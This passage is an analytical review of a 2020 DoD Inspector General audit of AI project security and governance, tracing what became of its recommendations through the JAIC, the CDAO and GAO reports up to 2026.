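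SCO's director described the protections at the contractor's site, including a roving patrol, a security station staffed around the clock, badge readers that logged each entry, and doors that required both a badge and a key. He thought adding the redacted measure was not "fiscally prudent." The OIG answered that a patrol could miss an incident in an area it had just left, and that the badge records would not show someone who got in without using a card. SP 800-171 requires contractors to protect and monitor their buildings and the infrastructure inside them, and the OIG thought the contractor had no way of monitoring access to where it kept DoD data.

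The general wording of SP 800-171 allows either view. The OIG was reasonable to let SCO's chief information officer accept the risk in writing instead, because SCO had made a decision about cost and risk, and someone senior should formally take responsibility for it.

### Did the sites hold data that needed protection?

Staff at three of the four service sites told the auditors that they did not yet have sensitive data. The Army and Air Force projects used open-source data that anyone could obtain. The Navy project was a cloud environment meant to store data from other AI projects, but those projects had not yet moved to it.

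This is awkward for the audit, because the auditors had excluded other projects for containing no DoD data. The Navy project seems to fail the same test, since its integration lead told them it was not using DoD data. The other two projects are less clear, because open-source data may become DoD data once a project has collected and processed it, and the Army's engineer had found it hard to tell when that happened. The classification guide that the OIG was asking the JAIC to write might have settled whether some of the audit's security findings were valid.

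General George also complained that, at the end of their visit to the Army site, the auditors had described the weaknesses as "items of consideration" that would not become findings until the site processed classified data. The DoD Inspector General did not address this claim in the public part of its reply, but answered that the project's leader had said the site might use classified or other sensitive data in the future. It made similar arguments about the Navy's plans and about the Air Force project, whose data could become sensitive as the collection grew.

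This is good advice, since a project can easily start to handle sensitive data before anyone tightens its security, but it is weaker as evidence that the sites were breaking the rules when the auditors visited. The three sites account for 5 of the 16 weaknesses. The other 11 were at the Marine Corps site and the two contractors, and they do not depend on what a project might do later.

### Threats specific to AI

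The auditors tested ordinary computer security. FedScoop said the controls they wanted appeared basic, and almost all would apply equally to a payroll system. There is a good case for starting with such controls, because an attacker who can walk into a server room or guess a password may be able to copy a model and its training data without knowing anything about machine learning.

But a site could pass all of these tests and still have an AI system that an enemy could fool. In his comments on the draft, the director of the Army's AI Task Force said that AI systems are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone designs an input to make a model fail. An attacker might, for example, alter an image slightly so that a model mistakes a truck for a building. He added that nobody can predict how a model will behave in every situation, and that attackers can exploit this.

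He wanted the JAIC to work with bodies such as NIST on protections specific to AI, and to maintain them throughout the life of any mission-critical model. He also proposed adding "counter AI" to the Army's operations security regulation, meaning the protection of data that military units generate and accidentally release, which an opponent could collect and analyze with its own AI. The OIG told him to send that proposal to the Army's policy office, and added no AI-specific test or control to its security recommendations.

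NIST later took up part of this work. In August 2025 it published a concept paper for a set of overlays, which adapt the controls in SP 800-53 to particular uses of AI and to components such as training data and model weights. In October 2026 it renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order required agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." NIST was still developing the overlays then, more than six years after the Army director asked for such protections.

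## What became of the recommendations, July 2020 to late 2026

Of the audit's 34 recommendations, 7 went to the JAIC, 20 to the four services and 7 to DTRA and SCO. At publication, the DoD Inspector General counted 3 as closed and 31 as open. By October 2025, its public list for the audit included only 3 open recommendations, all on basic security and none for the JAIC.

The list is a poor guide to how much DoD changed. The OIG apparently closed its recommendations on the definition and inventory of AI within nine months. But GAO was still asking DoD for common terms and a complete inventory in 2022, and the OIG itself was asking for key AI terms in 2024.

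### The OIG's tally

The DoD OIG began publishing an annual list of its open recommendations in 2017. Its *Compendium of Open Office of Inspector General Recommendations* (2021) covers those still open on March 31, 2021, nine months after the audit. Oversight.gov, where federal inspectors general post their reports, has later records.

| Office | Received | Closed at publication | Open in March 2021 | Open in October 2025 |
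|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAIC | 7 | 0 | 3 (A.1.e, f, g) | 0 |
| Army | 5 | 0 | 5 (B.1.a to e) | 0 |
| Marine Corps | 5 | 2 | 3 (B.1.a, b, e) | Probably 3 (B.1.a, b, e) |
| Navy | 5 | 0 | 4 (B.1.a, b, c, e) | 0 |
| Air Force | 5 | 0 | 5 (B.1.a to e) | Records conflict |

Three of the JAIC's recommendations were still open in 2021, covering the shared repository, legal and privacy standards, and collaboration. The other four, on the definition, the classification guide, the inventory and the process for keeping the inventory current, were no longer listed. The OIG had presumably closed them, but it gave no reasons in the compendium. This is surprising because the DoD CIO had disputed the recommendations on the definition and the guide, while the OIG had accepted his answers on the three that were still open.

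The services moved more slowly. The Army, Marine Corps and Air Force had accepted 13 recommendations that were open at publication, and the OIG had asked for proof of completion within 90 days. Nine months later all 13 were still open, including the five that the Air Force had promised to address with a single memorandum by July 1, 2020. The Navy had one fewer open recommendation than before. The one no longer open concerned the physical security measure that the Navy had disputed.

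This was slow, but not unusual for DoD. The DoD OIG reported that the department closed only a third of the recommendations in the 2020 compendium over the following year.

In October 2025 the DoD OIG listed three recommendations from the audit as open on Oversight.gov. They concerned passwords and multifactor authentication, monitoring for unusual activity, and securing server racks and keys. The Marine Corps is probably the service responsible for all three, though the list does not name one. The OIG tracks a shared recommendation separately for each office, and all three record numbers end in 2, which matches the Marine Corps's position as second in the wording of the recommendation. They are also the same three that the Marine Corps had open in 2021.

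By the same reasoning, record numbers ending in 4 belong to the Air Force. In May 2024, almost four years after the Air Force's memorandum was due, the DoD OIG still had two of these open, one on automatic locking and one on server racks and keys. Neither was on the October 2025 list. But in November 2025, separate pages on the same website still marked two more Air Force recommendations as open, one on passwords and one on monitoring. These pages may have been out of date. If they were correct, at least five recommendations were open.

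The Marine Corps's three recommendations had by then been open for more than five years. In March 2021, only 13% of the OIG's open recommendations were that old. The site's server racks may nonetheless have been secured, since the Marine Corps had reported fixing the problems there in 2020. Either missing paperwork or unfinished work could have kept the recommendations open. The OIG may have closed them since, but in August 2026 its page for the audit gave only a summary of the findings, with no current status.

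### From the JAIC to the CDAO

The JAIC was merged into a new office before it finished its governance work. On December 8, 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the CDAO, which combined the JAIC with the department's Chief Data Officer, the Defense Digital Service and the office behind Advana, a data and analytics platform (Congressional Research Service, 2025). On February 1, 2022, the CDAO declared itself ready to begin work. It inherited the JAIC's duties under section 238.

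The CDAO started at a higher level than the JAIC, which had begun under the CIO. The CDAO's chief reported directly to the Deputy Secretary and was to lead DoD's strategy and policy on data, analytics and AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* quotes the other functions that DoD gave the office in February 2022, which included removing barriers to adoption, building digital infrastructure and expanding the use of proven tools. They did not include control over the services' AI budgets, which RAND had proposed as one way to give the JAIC real authority.

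### Common terms, but the same definition

Congress had separately asked GAO to assess DoD's resources, capabilities and plans for AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2022) made seven recommendations, and DoD agreed to all of them. Three dealt with problems the OIG had raised in 2020: terminology, the inventory and the Joint Common Foundation. GAO later recorded what DoD did about each.

On September 1, 2023, the head of the CDAO issued a memorandum on common terms, the *Data Analytics and Artificial Intelligence Lexicon*. DoD aligned its data management terms with a lexicon from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and officials said they would start from a NIST glossary for AI terms. GAO considered its own recommendation implemented. It said DoD had issued the memorandum in response to that recommendation, and it did not credit the 2020 audit.

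Common terms can help people from different offices understand one another, but the OIG had wanted a definition of AI detailed enough for Components to identify and track their projects. DoD never seems to have settled on one. It replaced the 2018 Strategy in November 2023, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a later report with the same main title, still gives the Strategy's broad definition as DoD's own.

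### An inventory that was still incomplete

In 2022 GAO found that DoD had begun to identify and report its AI activities, but that its baseline inventory left out classified ones. Officials said they would add the classified activities in later phases. GAO also found that DoD had no overall plan with steps and deadlines for completing the inventory.

DoD eventually produced such a plan in response to a question from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. After President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, the office asked DoD how it would capture its AI investments. DoD sent it a roadmap with tasks, durations and estimated completion dates. GAO accepted the roadmap as meeting its own recommendation too, but this did not establish that the inventory was complete.

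CDAO officials told GAO that by February 2026 DoD was reporting 378 AI use cases. The auditors' 2019 list had 446 projects, but comparing the two counts does not show whether military AI grew or shrank, or how fast. A use case is a specific situation in which someone uses AI, so one project may have several, and a project still in the laboratory may have none.

### The end of the Joint Common Foundation

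The Joint Common Foundation was the DoD CIO's answer to the request for a central repository. In January 2023 officials told GAO that they had finished merging key parts of it into Advana. The CDAO confirmed in a September 2025 memorandum to GAO that DoD had stopped supporting the foundation and had developed alternatives to meet the same needs. It said individual users and programs across DoD had adopted them. GAO had recommended a plan to bring users onto the foundation. It closed that recommendation as implemented, although the foundation no longer existed.

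Merging two overlapping platforms may well have been sensible, but several alternatives for different users do not clearly provide the single place to share tools, data and policies that the OIG had asked for. The OIG's recommendation on the repository was open in March 2021 and gone from the public list by October 2025. Without a closure date, outsiders cannot tell whether the OIG closed it because of the foundation, the merged platform or the alternatives.

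### The OIG returns in 2024

The DoD OIG (2024) reviewed AI governance again in DODIG-2025-039, an evaluation of the CDAO published on November 14, 2024. The evaluators had also planned to examine how the CDAO bought and developed AI, but they dropped that part after finding that basic policy was unfinished. The 2020 auditors had similarly changed their question when they found no governance framework.

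Three documents were late or incomplete when the evaluators finished in June 2024:

- a directive setting out the CDAO's authority, which the Deputy Secretary had wanted by June 1, 2022
- an instruction to accompany it, covering DoD's data, analytics and AI activities
- an implementation plan for the strategy that DoD had published in November 2023

Officials blamed the delay in the directive on the coordination it needed across DoD and on a staff shortage in the office that publishes policy. The CDAO was responsible for "digital infrastructure" that would help Components develop AI, and the DoD CIO was responsible for DoD's information systems, but the two offices disagreed about what "infrastructure" covered and who did what. They were working together on a database to define and track AI spending, a problem that RAND had described in 2019.

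The DoD OIG also found more than 60 official documents that still assigned duties or ownership to the CDAO's four predecessors, including the JAIC. The new draft directive and instruction would have canceled or absorbed only six of them. In 2024, someone looking up who was responsible for an AI policy could therefore have found an office that DoD had closed two years earlier.

The OIG made two recommendations to the CDAO. The first was to publish an implementation plan that defined key terms and explained how DoD would measure its progress. The second was to review the old documents and then get the directive and instruction approved.

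John Turner, the CDAO's acting deputy chief for policy, neither agreed nor disagreed. He said that the implementation guidance did not need a separate signature because the strategy already had formal approval, and that a working group had been following the guidance for months. He said the guidance was distributed on March 12, 2023, which must be a mistake, since DoD did not publish the strategy until that November. GAO gives the date as March 2024. Turner conceded that the OIG had made "a credible claim" that DoD might not be achieving the full benefits of AI, but he attributed this to the department's separate, poorly connected organizations.

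He also argued that key terms belonged in the instruction instead of the implementation guidance. The OIG accepted this and closed its first recommendation after receiving the guidance. It kept the second open until the CDAO published the directive and the instruction, with the terms included.

The evaluators did not mention the 2020 audit. The omission is strange because they were asking the JAIC's successor for something close to what the OIG had asked of the JAIC, which the OIG had apparently already counted as done. Comparing the two requests would have shown whether DoD had lost earlier work in the reorganization or had never really completed it.

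The CDAO issued its charter in November 2024, more than two years late. GAO had recommended guidance in 2022 defining the Components' roles in working together on AI, and officials had said in September 2024 that a directive on this would follow the charter. The CDAO had still not published the directive in August 2025, and this was the only one of GAO's seven recommendations still open.

### Another move and a push for speed

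That same month, DoD placed the CDAO under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering and ordered an update to the nine-month-old charter. The CDAO no longer reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. Some analysts warned that the move could sideline DoD's AI work, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said the change was helping the office move faster.

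Both views can be true. The CDAO may find it easier to deliver tools now that it sits closer to the department's other technology offices, but without a direct line to the Deputy Secretary, it has a harder time settling disputes with the services or the CIO. The 2020 governance recommendations depended more on settling disputes than on delivering tools.

In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense issued a new AI strategy that put speed first and called for an "AI first" fighting force. The strategy set new timelines for developing AI and required metrics for how new tools affect missions. DoD also redefined Responsible AI, its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy and to applying the 2020 ethical principles. According to GAO, Responsible AI now included using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

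### GAO's 2026 report

GAO examined Responsible AI in October 2026, again at Congress's request. It found problems with coordination and staffing at the CDAO.

DoD set up a Responsible AI Working Council in May 2021 to help Components work together. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), drawing on GAO's findings, reported that CDAO officials acknowledged the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. They said they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four Components told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems that collaboration would have helped with. Air Force officials, for example, had trouble getting practices from other Components while building their own governance structure. The council had resumed meeting but still had no charter.

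The office had also filled only three of its ten authorized positions for Responsible AI as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). This figure covers a specialized group, not the whole CDAO or everyone in DoD who works on AI safety, and it was eight months old when GAO published it. In the JAIC's early years, officials also gave hiring as one reason for their slow progress on governance.

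DoD also had trouble identifying its wider AI workforce. GAO had separately recommended that the CDAO set a timeline for defining who belonged to that workforce. DoD planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish. As of September 2025, GAO had received no further update.

GAO surveyed ten DoD Components about one use case each to see how they applied Responsible AI. Four respondents said that no requirements for their case matched DoD's Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

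Like the six sites in the 2020 audit, the ten selected cases cannot support an estimate for all of DoD. They are fewer than 3% of the 378 cases that DoD had reported. The answers also depend on how well each respondent knew the project, and a project without a matching requirement could still have other safeguards. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because a person answering for a use case should know whether anyone will check its outputs after deployment.

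GAO recommended that the CDAO define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule, and that it address the staffing needs. Bot Mutiny reported that DoD agreed to both. GAO also asked Congress to consider directing DoD to carry out its earlier recommendations on similar AI problems.
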